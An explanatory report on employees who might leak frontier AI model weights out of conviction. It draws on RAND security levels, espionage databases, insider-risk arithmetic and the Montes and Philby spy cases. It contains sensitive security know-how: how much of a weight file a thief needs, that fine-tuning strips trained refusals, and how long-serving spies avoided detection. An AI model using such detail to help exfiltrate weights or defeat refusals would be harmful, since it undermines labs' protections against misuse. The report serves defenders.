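# Employees who leak AI model weights slowly and out of belief: the evidence and the defences

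## What would a slow leak of model weights out of belief look like?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. They determine almost everything the model can do, and they are stored in very large but otherwise ordinary files that anyone with the right access can copy. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly keep these files secret. Rival firms, criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to have them. Hackers would have to break in to steal the weights, but an employee who already works with them would not. Some employees might take them for money, and others out of belief, whether loyalty to a country or a conviction about who ought to control AI or how fast it ought to advance. An employee who acts from belief can also be patient and stay in the job for years.

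Nobody has publicly documented such a leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public instance of weight theft of any kind as of December 2025. Any account of a slow leak therefore has to draw on what the weights are, who has access to them, and what is known about insiders elsewhere.

### What a stolen copy is worth

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND that shaped most later work, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These figures are dated, but the gap between training and running costs explains the appeal of theft. A thief gets the model without the money, data and research that went into training it. The thief still needs enough computing power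 to run the model, plus its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

A lab guards against misuse of its model partly by running it on its own servers, where it can monitor what customers ask, block requests and close accounts. It also trains the model to refuse certain requests. A thief avoids the monitoring and blocking by running the copy on other machines. The trained refusals are copied with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with a little more training, called fine-tuning. Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, makes both points in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the thief also escapes the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push a lab to be careful.

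Nevo said that how much it matters that a stolen model may be out of date in a few months depends on what one fears. In a contest between countries over who has the best models, a theft loses value as newer models arrive, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, a better model elsewhere doesn't make the stolen one less dangerous.

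Nevo put the number of people with access to the weights in the hundreds, even at the labs that took security most seriously in 2024. Those who need access include model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model. But RAND observed that most uses of the weights do not require anyone to read them in full. A researcher can send inputs to the model and study the outputs without being able to copy it. The people who matter most for theft are those who can read the whole file or make new copies of it.

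Nevo also illustrated how very small doubts about individual employees add up over a large staff. If a chief executive is 98 percent confident in each of 50 employees who can read the weights, the chance that none of them steals is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is about 64 percent. Nobody has measured the 2 percent, which is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each employee's choice is independent of the others'. With 300 people and 99.9 percent confidence in each, the chance of a leak is lower, but still about 26 percent.

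### Insiders, leakers and whistleblowers

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, use "insider" only for someone whom an organization has trusted with access and who breaks that trust in a way that could do damage. Official definitions vary. The US government's, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers harm that a person does through authorized access "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes an engineer who does harm by mistake. Britain's personnel security authority used to count only people who exploited their access for unauthorized purposes or intended to. Since 2023 it has counted everyone who has or once had access, and it calls the dangerous minority "insider threats".

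For a leak out of belief, the useful definition of an insider is the narrow one, a person with authorized access who knowingly uses it against the organization's interests. The older British wording had the merit of including intention, so it also covered an employee who made up their mind years ago but has not yet acted, although such a person is much harder to identify in practice.

People use "leak" for several acts that differ mainly in who receives the material. A spy passes secrets to a foreign government and hopes nobody finds out. When someone publishes secrets, the lab learns of the loss but can do little about it, because strangers will have already downloaded the file. Someone who takes secrets to a rival company often wants money or a better job, although an engineer might sincerely think the rival deserves to win. A lawful whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to somebody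 entitled to hear it, such as a regulator or a designated office inside the company. Which disclosures the law protects varies by country.

Whistleblowing in this sense is not betrayal, and security specialists do not treat it as such. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting the methods behind AI models, lists whistleblower reporting and protection among a lab's basic security measures. Whistleblowing also does not normally require the weights. A regulator who suspects that a lab hid a dangerous test result needs that result, and it is hard to think of a lawful complaint that would require handing over a complete working copy of the model.

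The categories are less clear to the employee. RAND pointed out that a recruiter need not say who they work for and can build a story around what the employee already believes. An employee who wants labs to be more open might meet a supposed journalist, and one who thinks AI is moving too fast might meet a supposed ally. Such an employee may think they are informing the public while supplying a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideology as ways an insider might become compromised. The last two overlap in a case like this, because the recruiter works through the employee's beliefs.

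### Three senses of "slow"

*AI Security Priorities* also warns that one compromised insider could take years of research "in minutes". The copying may well be that fast, but a betrayal can still be slow in at least three other ways, which need not occur together.

An employee may hold the loyalty behind a leak for years before acting on it, perhaps since before they applied for the job. RAND describes states that train promising candidates in advance and steer them toward sensitive posts. Martin and Mercer find that this pattern is less common and that most known insiders turned after joining. In either case, the employer may have nothing to detect for a long time except the person's state of mind.

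The employee may instead make many small disclosures, such as a document one month and the answer to a question the next, none of them large enough to stand out.

Or discovery may take a long time. Martin and Mercer's archetype is the spy in a sensitive government office who works for a foreign service for years, and they suspect that the best insiders are never discovered. They say organizations underestimate the problem for this reason, treating a lack of known cases as evidence that there are none. Likewise, the lack of weight thefts on the public record doesn't show that none have happened.

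Leaking out of belief and leaking slowly are separate problems. An employee might hold a conviction for six years, copy a file in one afternoon and be arrested within the week. Another might arrive with no particular loyalties, gradually start passing on research notes and continue until retirement. Background checks have some chance of finding an old loyalty, and limits on outgoing data have some chance against a slow leak of files, but each does little about the other problem.

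### Part of a model is worth little, and one idea can be worth a lot

Small disclosures suit documents better than model weights, because a single page is usually worth something by itself, whereas weights function together. RAND doubted that 1 percent of a model's weights would be of any meaningful use to a thief.

A thief needs much less than the whole file, however. A model that stores each weight in 16 bits still performs decently with 4, so a thief might need only a quarter of the data. Many frontier models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parts for any given input. RAND said that a portion such as 25 percent of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If both reductions applied in full to a one-terabyte model, about 60 gigabytes would remain. RAND advised defenders to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of the file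 size, and warned that researchers would probably find more ways to reduce it.

A thief who takes weights in small pieces also has to finish copying one model before the lab retires it. Labs replace their models, and half of one model joined to half of its successor will not run.

Unlike model weights, algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind a model) can be small. Some are large, such as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design that underlies most modern language models. The experts thought it was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, which a cap on data leaving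 a server would not prevent.

A stolen model works as soon as somebody runs it, whereas a stolen training method is of little direct use without chips, data and good engineers. A recipient who has those can apply the method to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had learned early about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. That adversary would have gained no model, but it would have had an advantage in every language model it trained afterwards. Such an advantage can last for years, or for only a few weeks if someone else has the same idea.

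### What a patient insider could still offer

For these reasons, copying one weight file piece by piece seems an awkward way to betray a lab, and an employee who stays for years has other things to pass on.

One advantage of leaking slowly is access to successive models. A model stolen once becomes outdated, but an employee who keeps the job will be there for the next one and may see it long before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts labs' internal models among the high-value targets for theft and names employees and contractors with privileged access as a threat to them.

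Insiders also know the defences. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that, in AI in particular, insiders start with valid credentials and a familiarity with the systems that outsiders have to work for. Their access and familiarity tend to grow with time. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which people change roles but keep their old permissions, and add that insiders may also hold authority over colleagues. After several years, an insider could tell a better-equipped partner a great deal about how the lab protects itself, and would still have that knowledge after resigning.

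The most plausible slow leak would probably consist mainly of information about methods and defences, passed on over a long period. If the insider copied weights at all, they would do it once, quickly, at a moment they chose. This is an inference from the nature of the material, and there is no public case to test it against.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

How hard such a person is to stop depends heavily on whether anyone supports them. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and pairs each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5).

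| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
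| OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with state resources built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The claims get weaker toward the bottom of the table, and in 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet achieve SL5. The threat model includes insiders only from SL3 up. RAND left them out at SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

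OC3 covers both employees acting alone and much better-resourced groups, with ten professionals and a million dollars. RAND put them in one class because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. A lone believer, someone who privately decides that the world should have the weights, also belongs in this class, alongside RAND's example of the disgruntled employee.

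An employee directed by a foreign intelligence service belongs in a higher category. OC4 and OC5 operations include specialists in human intelligence and can draw on a state's legal cover and its power to intercept communications, and the employee adds inside access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore deal with planted operatives at level four. Their main defence is to divide information so that one operative can reach only one part of it, and they concede that the operative remains hard to detect.

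The employer may be unable to tell whether an engineer is acting alone or for a foreign service. When a foreign service takes charge, the threat rises from OC3 to OC4 or above, even though the engineer's convictions, permissions and personnel file stay the same. A lab can reach SL3, truthfully say that it defends against insiders, and still be unprepared for an insider directed by a state. A control that would stop the engineer acting alone may fail once a state supplies planning, technical help and patience, so evidence that a control works against "insiders" should specify which kind.

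SL3 is also about as far as outsiders think most labs have got. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly that level, and the speaker in an undated talk, *Security*, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. These are estimates because labs do not publish the details. The labs seem to expect stronger opponents. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that they were recruiting from the intelligence services to deal with foreign states.

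## How often do people betray secrets out of belief?

AI labs do not publish figures on employees who betray them, so an estimate has to start with betrayals elsewhere. The best-documented group is Americans who spied against their own government. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre for personnel security, has kept a database of them for decades, compiled mostly from public sources such as newspapers and biographies. The database held 150 people in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), 173 in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) and 209 in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017).

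About a quarter of those 209 people spied mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause. Among those who began in 1990 or later, more than a third did, nearly as many as spied mainly for money.

Everyone in the database is a US citizen. Most were convicted of espionage, attempted espionage or conspiracy to commit espionage. The researchers also included people who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, and people who defected, died or received immunity before trial if the evidence against them was clear. In 2008 Herbig added people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign government, if there was evidence that they had collected information for it. Prosecutors had been using that charge more often, probably because it requires less proof of intent. The authorities stopped 54 of the 209 people in the database before they had passed on any information.

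### Counting motives

Coders read the file on each person and recorded every motive they found: money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement, ingratiation (a wish to please someone), coercion, thrills, or recognition. If a person had several, the coders chose the main one. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime, because spies tend to see their own motives more favourably once they are caught, but for some people they had only the later account. Herbig calls the ranking "necessarily a subjective judgment". Asking the spies directly has not worked much better. Herbig and Wiskoff describe a US government project that interviewed convicted spies between 1983 and 1998. Its interviewers asked different people different questions and lacked rigorous definitions, and the project was eventually suspended.

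"Divided loyalties" is the category closest to acting from belief, but it is wider than ideology. The first PERSEREC report, in 1992, used the word "ideology" to mean commitment to a rival system such as Communism. By 2002 the researchers had widened the category to include attachment to another country or ethnic group, because they could not separate the two. It therefore includes both committed Marxists and people who wanted to help the country they were born in.

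An AI employee who thinks everyone should have the weights might also belong in that category, since its definition includes causes. But few people in the database resemble that employee. Of 77 disclosures or attempted disclosures by people who began in 1990 or later, seven were to the American public, usually through journalists. Almost all the rest were to foreign governments or other foreign recipients.

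The table below groups people by when they began spying. The figures come from Herbig's 2017 report. Where the report gives counts, the percentages are calculated from them.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Main motive: money | 30 (44%) | 47 (64%) | 25 (37%) |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (36%) |
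| Main motive: disgruntlement | 12 (18%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Volunteered (where known) | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 (9%) | 29 (39%) | 19 (28%) |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 (37%) | 19 (26%) | 12 (18%) |

The 1980s look unusual because a wave of young, low-ranking servicemen tried to sell secrets and usually failed. After that, a smaller share of offenders acted mainly for money, and the share with divided loyalties doubled. Herbig suggests that easier travel and communication help people keep up foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. She adds that the database had also come to include more kinds of offence.

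These reports are easy to misquote because one person can have several motives. In the 2017 summary, money makes up 28 percent of the motives recorded for the most recent group, and divided loyalties make up 22 percent. The group had 67 people and 134 recorded motives. Money played some part for 55 percent of the people, and divided loyalties for 45 percent.

Of the 37 American spies since 1990 in Herbig's data, eight (22 percent) acted solely from divided loyalties. The share given in the 2008 summary is higher, at 57 percent, because it counts only the 14 spies who had a single motive.

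The 2008 group was also small enough for new cases to change the result. Divided loyalties was the main motive for 17 of the 37 people (46 percent), compared with 27 percent for money. By 2017 the group had grown by 30 people. The number motivated mainly by money had risen by 15 and the number motivated mainly by divided loyalties by seven, which brought the two almost level. Leaks, breaches of export law and economic espionage made up more of the database by then. Both reports show belief becoming more important after the Cold War, but how much more depends on which crimes count as espionage.

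Motives can also be mixed and change over time. Two-thirds of the most recent group had more than one. Foreign intelligence services encourage new spies to take money early on, even those who say they don't want it, and 17 of the 150 people in the 2002 database admitted that money had become their reason to keep spying. Herbig and Wiskoff found disgruntlement in 28 of the 43 volunteers with several motives. The coding was meant to capture why a person started, but a believer who later took money and complained about the boss could easily be coded under the wrong motive.

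### Do believers last longer?

Nearly three-fifths of the 209 volunteered, without waiting to be recruited. Believers were similar, since 18 of the 33 people with divided loyalties in the 2002 database also volunteered. An organization that watches only for foreign recruiters would miss people like them.

Idealism explains only a minority of the many unpaid cases. Of the 94 spies who received nothing, 46 were caught before they had anything to be paid for, and only 24, about a quarter, acted from commitment to a country or cause and did not seek money.

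Of the 155 people who passed information, 56 kept going for at least five years. That share fell from 37 percent of the earliest group to 18 percent of the latest, a decline Herbig calls "heartening". Some of the decline must come from the data ending in 2015. Somebody who began in 2012 could not have reached five years by then, and somebody who began in 2005 and was still undiscovered in 2015 is not in the table.

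Herbig and Wiskoff report that, of the 47 people who spied only for money, the authorities stopped 21 before they had passed anything on, but they stopped only one of the 13 who acted only from divided loyalties that early. None of the three reports has a table comparing motive with length of spying.

People with divided loyalties may have lasted longer than those who spied for money because of their jobs and handlers rather than their beliefs. Of the 33 people with divided loyalties, 27 were civilians, who were generally less likely to fail at the start, whereas the money group included many young servicemen. Having a professional handler also helped. Of the 32 people recruited by a foreign intelligence service, 13 lasted five years or more, compared with 13 of the 94 volunteers.

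Between the 2008 and 2017 tables, the two older groups, people who began spying before 1990, grew from 136 to 142. Among them, the number who had spied for five years or more and the number whose main motive was divided loyalties each rose by six. Every other total for length and main motive stayed the same. Unless corrections to older entries happened to cancel out, all six additions were long-serving spies who acted mainly from belief.

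Six people is a very small sample, and five of them seem to have been recruited, so the handler may again be part of the explanation. Still, this is what one would expect if believers stay hidden longer than other spies. If they do, the database undercounts them, especially in the latest group, whose cases have had the least time to come out.

### Stolen company secrets

Because a frontier lab is a company, spying on private organizations is relevant as well as spying on the government. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists 1,485 people identified between 1990 and 2019 as having spied on either kind of target on American soil.

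The total is less useful than it looks because 815 of these people had broken arms export laws. Some of them sent military technology to foreign governments, but 281 supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. Excluding the arms cases leaves 670 people, ten times as many as in PERSEREC's most recent group, which covers a slightly shorter period.

Among the 670, the largest category of beneficiary was personal gain inside the United States, with 177 people, followed by China with 175 and Iran with 85. Most people in the personal-gain category stole trade secrets to build a business or make an illicit deal, but it also includes whistleblowers who exposed government secrets for idealistic reasons. The category therefore combines some of the people most clearly acting from belief with those acting for profit.

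Nowrasteh coded who benefited from each theft, but not the thief's motive. He assumed that foreign-born spies meant to help the country they came from unless there was evidence otherwise. If someone stole a design to start a company abroad, Nowrasteh counted the country where the company was based as the beneficiary. An engineer who took a design to China purely to get rich would therefore be one of the 175.

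The two motives can be hard to tell apart. One Chinese recruitment plan offers overseas scientists salaries, research funding and laboratory space, so joining it can help both a scientist's career and the Chinese state. Ancestry is also a poor guide to loyalty. Including the arms cases, 99 of the 276 people who spied for China were not ethnically Chinese.

Government and company data differ partly because the stolen secrets have different uses. A naval officer who steals a war plan can give it to a foreign power or a journalist, but can't use it to start a business. An engineer who steals a product design can take it to a new employer or use it to compete with the old one. Company secrets therefore attract thieves who would have no use for most military secrets, and this alone would make belief look like a rarer motive in company data.

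The databases also cover different people. PERSEREC counts only citizens, whereas 890 of the 1,485 people in the Cato data were born abroad. The Cato data leave out people who faced lawsuits from their employers but no criminal charges, and they can't include anyone whose employer quietly let them resign.

A frontier lab has both kinds of secret, since its training methods would help a start-up and its weights would interest a foreign state. The typical thief at a lab is therefore probably someone planning to change jobs. People who steal out of belief are likely to be a minority, though the government cases suggest that they may stay longest.

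### The cases nobody has found

Both databases include only spies who were discovered and whose cases became public. The best indication of how many people this can leave out comes from Venona, a project in which American codebreakers deciphered some of the cables that Soviet intelligence sent during the Second World War. They found codenames for about 350 Americans who were cooperating with Soviet intelligence, which is more people than PERSEREC has recorded for 1947 to 2015.

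Many Americans who spied for the Soviet Union in those years were idealists who thought it was the world's best hope against fascism. Only a handful of American citizens were convicted of espionage in the 1950s, partly because prosecutors could not use the cables in court without revealing that the United States had read them. The project stayed secret until 1995. Herbig and Wiskoff left out the wartime cases to concentrate on the Cold War. That was reasonable for their purposes, but their percentages therefore omit what was probably the largest wave of American spying out of belief.

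The number of known spies also depends on whether a government wants to prosecute them. A secret 1954 agreement let the CIA decide whether to refer employees suspected of crimes to the Justice Department, until President Ford ended the arrangement in 1976. Until then, officials often preferred to ease spies out quietly, since a trial might expose more secrets. The policy changed in the late 1970s, and new laws in 1978 and 1980 made it easier to investigate and try spies while protecting classified material. Known cases then rose from about two new spies a year in the 1970s to six in the 1980s. Herbig and Wiskoff consider changes in prosecution policy the main reason for such rises and falls. A company that worries about its reputation or investors has similar reasons to keep a case quiet.

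The counts may also be too high. Nowrasteh quotes a former prosecutor, Mark Rasch: "If you're looking everywhere for spies, you will find spies everywhere". His data include 17 Chinese-born people identified from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. Either more spying or more investigators looking for Chinese spies would produce that increase, so the count isn't evidence for one over the other.

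### An estimate for one lab

With those warnings, a rough rate for the 1990s is one new spy a year for every 1.5 million security clearances. Herbig and Wiskoff found that about two Americans a year began spying in that decade, and put the number of active US clearances in 2000 at about 3 million. About three spies a year were caught in the 1990s, and using that number instead gives one per million. For the 1980s, the rate was at most about one per 700,000, based on six new spies a year and the 4.3 million clearances that the Defense Department alone had in 1985.

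These rates are so similar that the choice of decade hardly matters. They slightly overstate the rate among people with clearances, because about a quarter of the spies in the 2002 database had no clearance and relied on accomplices, memory or theft. The Cato study's figure is much lower, about one in 14 million per year without the arms cases, but it divides by everyone in the country, including visitors, and most of those people have no secrets to steal.

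Suppose that 1,000 people at a lab have access to something worth stealing, and that each has the same small chance, r, of turning against the lab in any given year. Nevo's calculation for 50 employees then extends to N people over T years, and the chance that at least one of them turns is:

1 − (1 − r)^(N×T)

With 1,000 people and five years, N×T is 5,000. At the known rate of one in 1.5 million, the chance is about 0.3 percent, or one in 300. The next table repeats the calculation with higher rates. Its last column counts only people who act mainly from belief, assuming they make up 36 percent of insiders at the lab, the same share as among Americans who began spying in 1990 or later.

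| Yearly rate per person | Multiple of the known rate | Chance of at least one insider in five years | Chance of at least one acting mainly from belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1.5 million | 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 39% | 16% |

The problem looks easy to dismiss in the top row and alarming in the bottom one. Every row uses the same formula, so the disagreement is entirely about the value of r.

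There are two main reasons to think that r is higher than the known rate. First, some spies go undetected. If the authorities publicly identify only one spy in five, the true rate is five times the known one. Second, the lab is a more valuable target. Many of those 3 million clearances belonged to people in routine jobs of little interest to foreign services, whereas everyone in the lab's 1,000 has access to something a foreign state might badly want. If that makes betrayal three times as likely, the two factors together multiply the known rate by 15, which gives the middle row.

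The bottom row would be right only if the authorities missed nine spies out of ten and the lab's staff were 15 times as likely to turn as the average person with a clearance. Those figures seem high, but after Venona they are hard to rule out. The middle row seems the more reasonable guess for a lab that foreign states are actively targeting, though nobody has the data to settle it.

High pay might lower the rate. Herbig and Wiskoff found that half of the 64 people who spied mainly for money, and whose circumstances are known, were in debt. Frontier labs pay their technical staff very well, which ought to remove some of that temptation. High pay would do little to deter people who act out of belief, so they might make up a larger share of a lab's insiders than the 36 percent in the table, even if there were fewer insiders overall.

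Like Nevo's version, the formula assumes that people choose independently, but betrayals cluster. In the 2002 database, 64 of the 150 people had worked in pairs or larger groups. For a given average rate, clustering makes a lab less likely to have any insider, but more likely to have several if it has one. The calculation also covers only people who turn during the five years, so it leaves out anyone who was already disloyal on the first day.

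Even the bottom row assumes a lower risk than Nevo's illustrative figure of a 2 percent chance that any given employee can't be trusted. Spread over five years, that 2 percent is about one employee in 250 per year, roughly 6,000 times the known rate for Americans with security clearances.

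## How did spies who acted from belief last for decades?

Ana Montes spied for Cuba without pay for 16 years while working at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US military. During that time, the DIA kept renewing her clearance and giving her awards. Her case is unusually well documented because the FBI set out its evidence in court and the Department of Defense Inspector General later investigated how the DIA had missed her. The Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) drew on more than 250,000 pages of documents, over 40 transcripts of her questioning and an interview with her. Government censors blacked out much of the published version, including most of the account of how investigators identified her.

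### Montes's recruitment and hiring

Montes, the daughter of a US Army doctor, took a clerical job at the Justice Department in 1979. The FBI checked her background the following year, heard only praise and found her eligible for access to top secret information. Her politics hardened afterwards, while she was also studying at a Johns Hopkins graduate school in Washington. She came to believe the United States was killing innocent people by backing the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. She said so openly, and most of the other students agreed with her.

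In the summer of 1984, a student who was already working for Cuban intelligence asked Montes to help some friends by translating news articles about Nicaragua. The "friends" were a Cuban intelligence officer in New York, and over dinner that December Montes agreed at once to help Nicaragua through Cuba. The following March she travelled secretly to Cuba for training. The Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* identifies the student as Marta Velazquez, who has stayed outside the United States since 2002 and has not stood trial.

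Montes applied to the DIA in June 1985. She always denied that Cuba had sent her there, although her lawyer told prosecutors during plea negotiations that it had. Unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the DIA did not give applicants a polygraph test. It let Montes start work that September on an interim clearance and opened her background investigation two days later.

The investigation ended in June 1986, when Montes had been working for Cuba for 18 months. It raised two warnings. A former colleague considered her disloyal because she opposed US policy in Nicaragua, and there were signs that she had given false information about her past. Her biographer Jim Popkin, interviewed in SpyCast's *Code Name Blue Wren* (2023), says this colleague was from the Justice Department. Montes correctly told the investigator that a citizen had every right to disagree with her government.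 Since she was still on probation, security staff suggested that the personnel office consider dismissing her. Officials could not agree on whether this was a security or a personnel problem, and nobody took formal action.

### Sixteen years at the DIA

Montes was very good at her job. The DIA promoted her three times in her first few years, her supervisors gave her difficult assignments, and the deputy head of US intelligence presented her with one of its highest awards. Colleagues found her cold and called her the "Queen of Cuba" behind her back. She learned to keep her opinions to herself, and the people who knew her politics did not think them extreme enough to worry about.

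She read secret reports at her desk, remembered the important parts and typed them up at home in the evening. Random bag searches at the DIA helped persuade her not to carry papers out. According to SpyCast, the CIA tested her memory after her arrest and found it good but not exceptional. CNN (2016) repeats the FBI's statement that she never took documents or electronic files home, but there seem to have been exceptions. In 1992 she used a privacy law to obtain her own DIA security file, which she photographed for the Cubans. Her handlers later told her to stop handing over printed or photographed material for the time being, so she had probably supplied some before.

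From 1986 until late 1998, Ana Montes met a Cuban handler in the Washington area every two or three weeks, usually at a restaurant. Over roughly 220 to 340 meetings, she didn't need to bring much to any one of them. FBI agent Stephen McCoy's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant, and Search Warrants* quotes messages recovered from her laptop. After she named an American intelligence officer working undercover in Cuba, the Cubans replied that they had been waiting for him "with open arms". Names and military plans, unlike model weights, are small enough to memorize.

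The DIA checked Montes again in 1991. Five colleagues and supervisors praised her, and she admitted misstating facts about her past on her application. A reviewer noted that she would "twist the truth" when it suited her, but thought the agency was unlikely to act on a six-year-old deception. She passed a polygraph test in 1994, and another routine review, completed in March 1997, raised no concerns. Each review covered the years since the previous one, in less depth than the original investigation, so later reviewers were not looking at 1984, when she was recruited.

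She kept spying after her original cause was gone. Nicaraguans voted the left-wing government out in 1990, the same year the DIA made her a full-time specialist on the country. She went on passing information about Nicaragua while she looked for a way to move to Cuban affairs, which she did in 1993. By then she had persuaded herself that the United States might invade Cuba next. An employer therefore can't rely on a convinced insider losing interest once the political dispute is over.

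### The colleague who suspected her

On February 24, 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two small aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Miami-based group of Cuban exiles. The day before, US officials had met with people from a Washington think tank who had just visited Cuba. Montes had arranged the meeting. Shortly after the attack, a think tank representative told the press that the US government shared the blame. One of Montes's coworkers suspected that Cuban intelligence had planned the sequence of events with Montes's help. He had also heard that she took a phone call during the crisis, became upset and left the Pentagon early.

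He reported his suspicions in April, and a DIA investigator interviewed Montes in November. She relaxed when she realized the questions were about the shootdown. Other people confirmed her account of the meeting, and the investigator found nothing to support the allegation. According to the FBI's *Ana Belén Montes*, the investigator filed the interview away until a new lead emerged four years later.

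The coworker was right about Montes, but the incident he cited couldn't prove it. The interviews covered only whether she had behaved improperly over one meeting, not whether she worked for Cuba. Two people who had worked with her, ten years apart, had now doubted her loyalty. Neither had evidence of spying, and an agency that removed everyone whose politics worried a colleague would lose many loyal analysts. Still, the DIA gave her more access instead of investigating her further. On May 15, 1997, it admitted her to a highly restricted programme, and McCoy quotes a message in which she told the Cubans about it the same day.

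### How investigators found her

Cuba sent orders to its agents by shortwave radio, as strings of numbers read aloud. In the late 1990s the NSA decoded some of these messages and found references to an "Agent S", evidently someone senior in US intelligence. The messages included unusually specific clues to the agent's identity, such as that the agent had visited the American base at Guantánamo Bay within a period of a few weeks.

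The FBI had this information by April 1998 but looked in the wrong place. It thought the spy probably worked at the CIA and was probably a man, since the Cubans wrote "he" about 70 percent of the time. Investigators tried to trace flights to Guantánamo, but the Air Force had destroyed one set of passenger records, as it routinely did after six months. The FBI also told very few people about the search, for fear that the spy would hear of it.

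An NSA analyst lost patience and, according to SpyCast, took the clues to the DIA in 2000 without permission from the FBI or her own managers. Scott Carmichael, the investigator who had interviewed Montes in 1996, compared them with the DIA's travel records and quickly found Montes's name. For going to the DIA, the analyst was threatened with dismissal from the NSA, and an FBI supervisor threatened her with prosecution.

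The FBI was right to fear a leak. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that the head of the FBI's Cuba unit described the Montes investigation to a trusted colleague, Robert Hanssen, who had begun spying for Moscow more than 20 years earlier. But secrecy had delayed the investigation by more than two years, and a larger group later kept quiet. At least 85 Defense Department employees eventually knew about the case, and Montes said nobody at the DIA had ever tipped her off.

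In May 2001 FBI agents secretly entered Ana Montes's apartment and copied her laptop. Her Cuban handlers had told her to wipe it after every message, but she had only deleted the files. One recovered file contained 150 groups of numbers that exactly matched a Cuban broadcast from February 1999. In four months of surveillance the agents never saw her meet a Cuban officer or hand over a document, but they saw her make short calls to a pager from public telephones, although she owned a mobile phone. The FBI wanted to keep watching her. After the attacks of September 11, however, the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she worked, was about to put her on a team supporting the war in Afghanistan, and its director refused to wait. The FBI arrested her on September 21. She pleaded guilty and served most of a 25-year sentence before her release in 2023.

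Speaking of Ana Montes, one counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky". Luck explains the decoded messages better than what followed, when the FBI had a nearly unique clue and the DIA had the matching record. The Inspector General's staff counted at least 11 instances in which indifferent managers kept information from moving between agencies. Peter Lapp, one of the FBI agents on the case, says in True Spies' *The Queen of Cuba, Part 1* that in a perfect world somebody would have detected her far earlier.

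### Philby and the Cambridge spies

Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby in 1934, a year after he left Cambridge. He had come to see Communism as the only serious opponent of fascism. His recruiter wanted able young people who might one day hold important jobs, and told them to hide their politics. Philby dropped his left-wing friends, joined a society that promoted friendship with Nazi Germany, and reported on the Spanish Civil War from General Franco's side. He entered MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in 1940. His vetting involved little more than a senior officer asking his father about his student Communism, which his father dismissed as schoolboy nonsense.

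By the end of the Second World War, Philby was running the MI6 section that worked against the Soviet Union. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet officer in Istanbul, offered to identify Soviet agents in the British government. The offer came to Philby, who warned Moscow, and Soviet officials took Volkov home before the British reached him. Defectors are among the few people who can expose a well-hidden spy, and Philby's job allowed him to stop this one.

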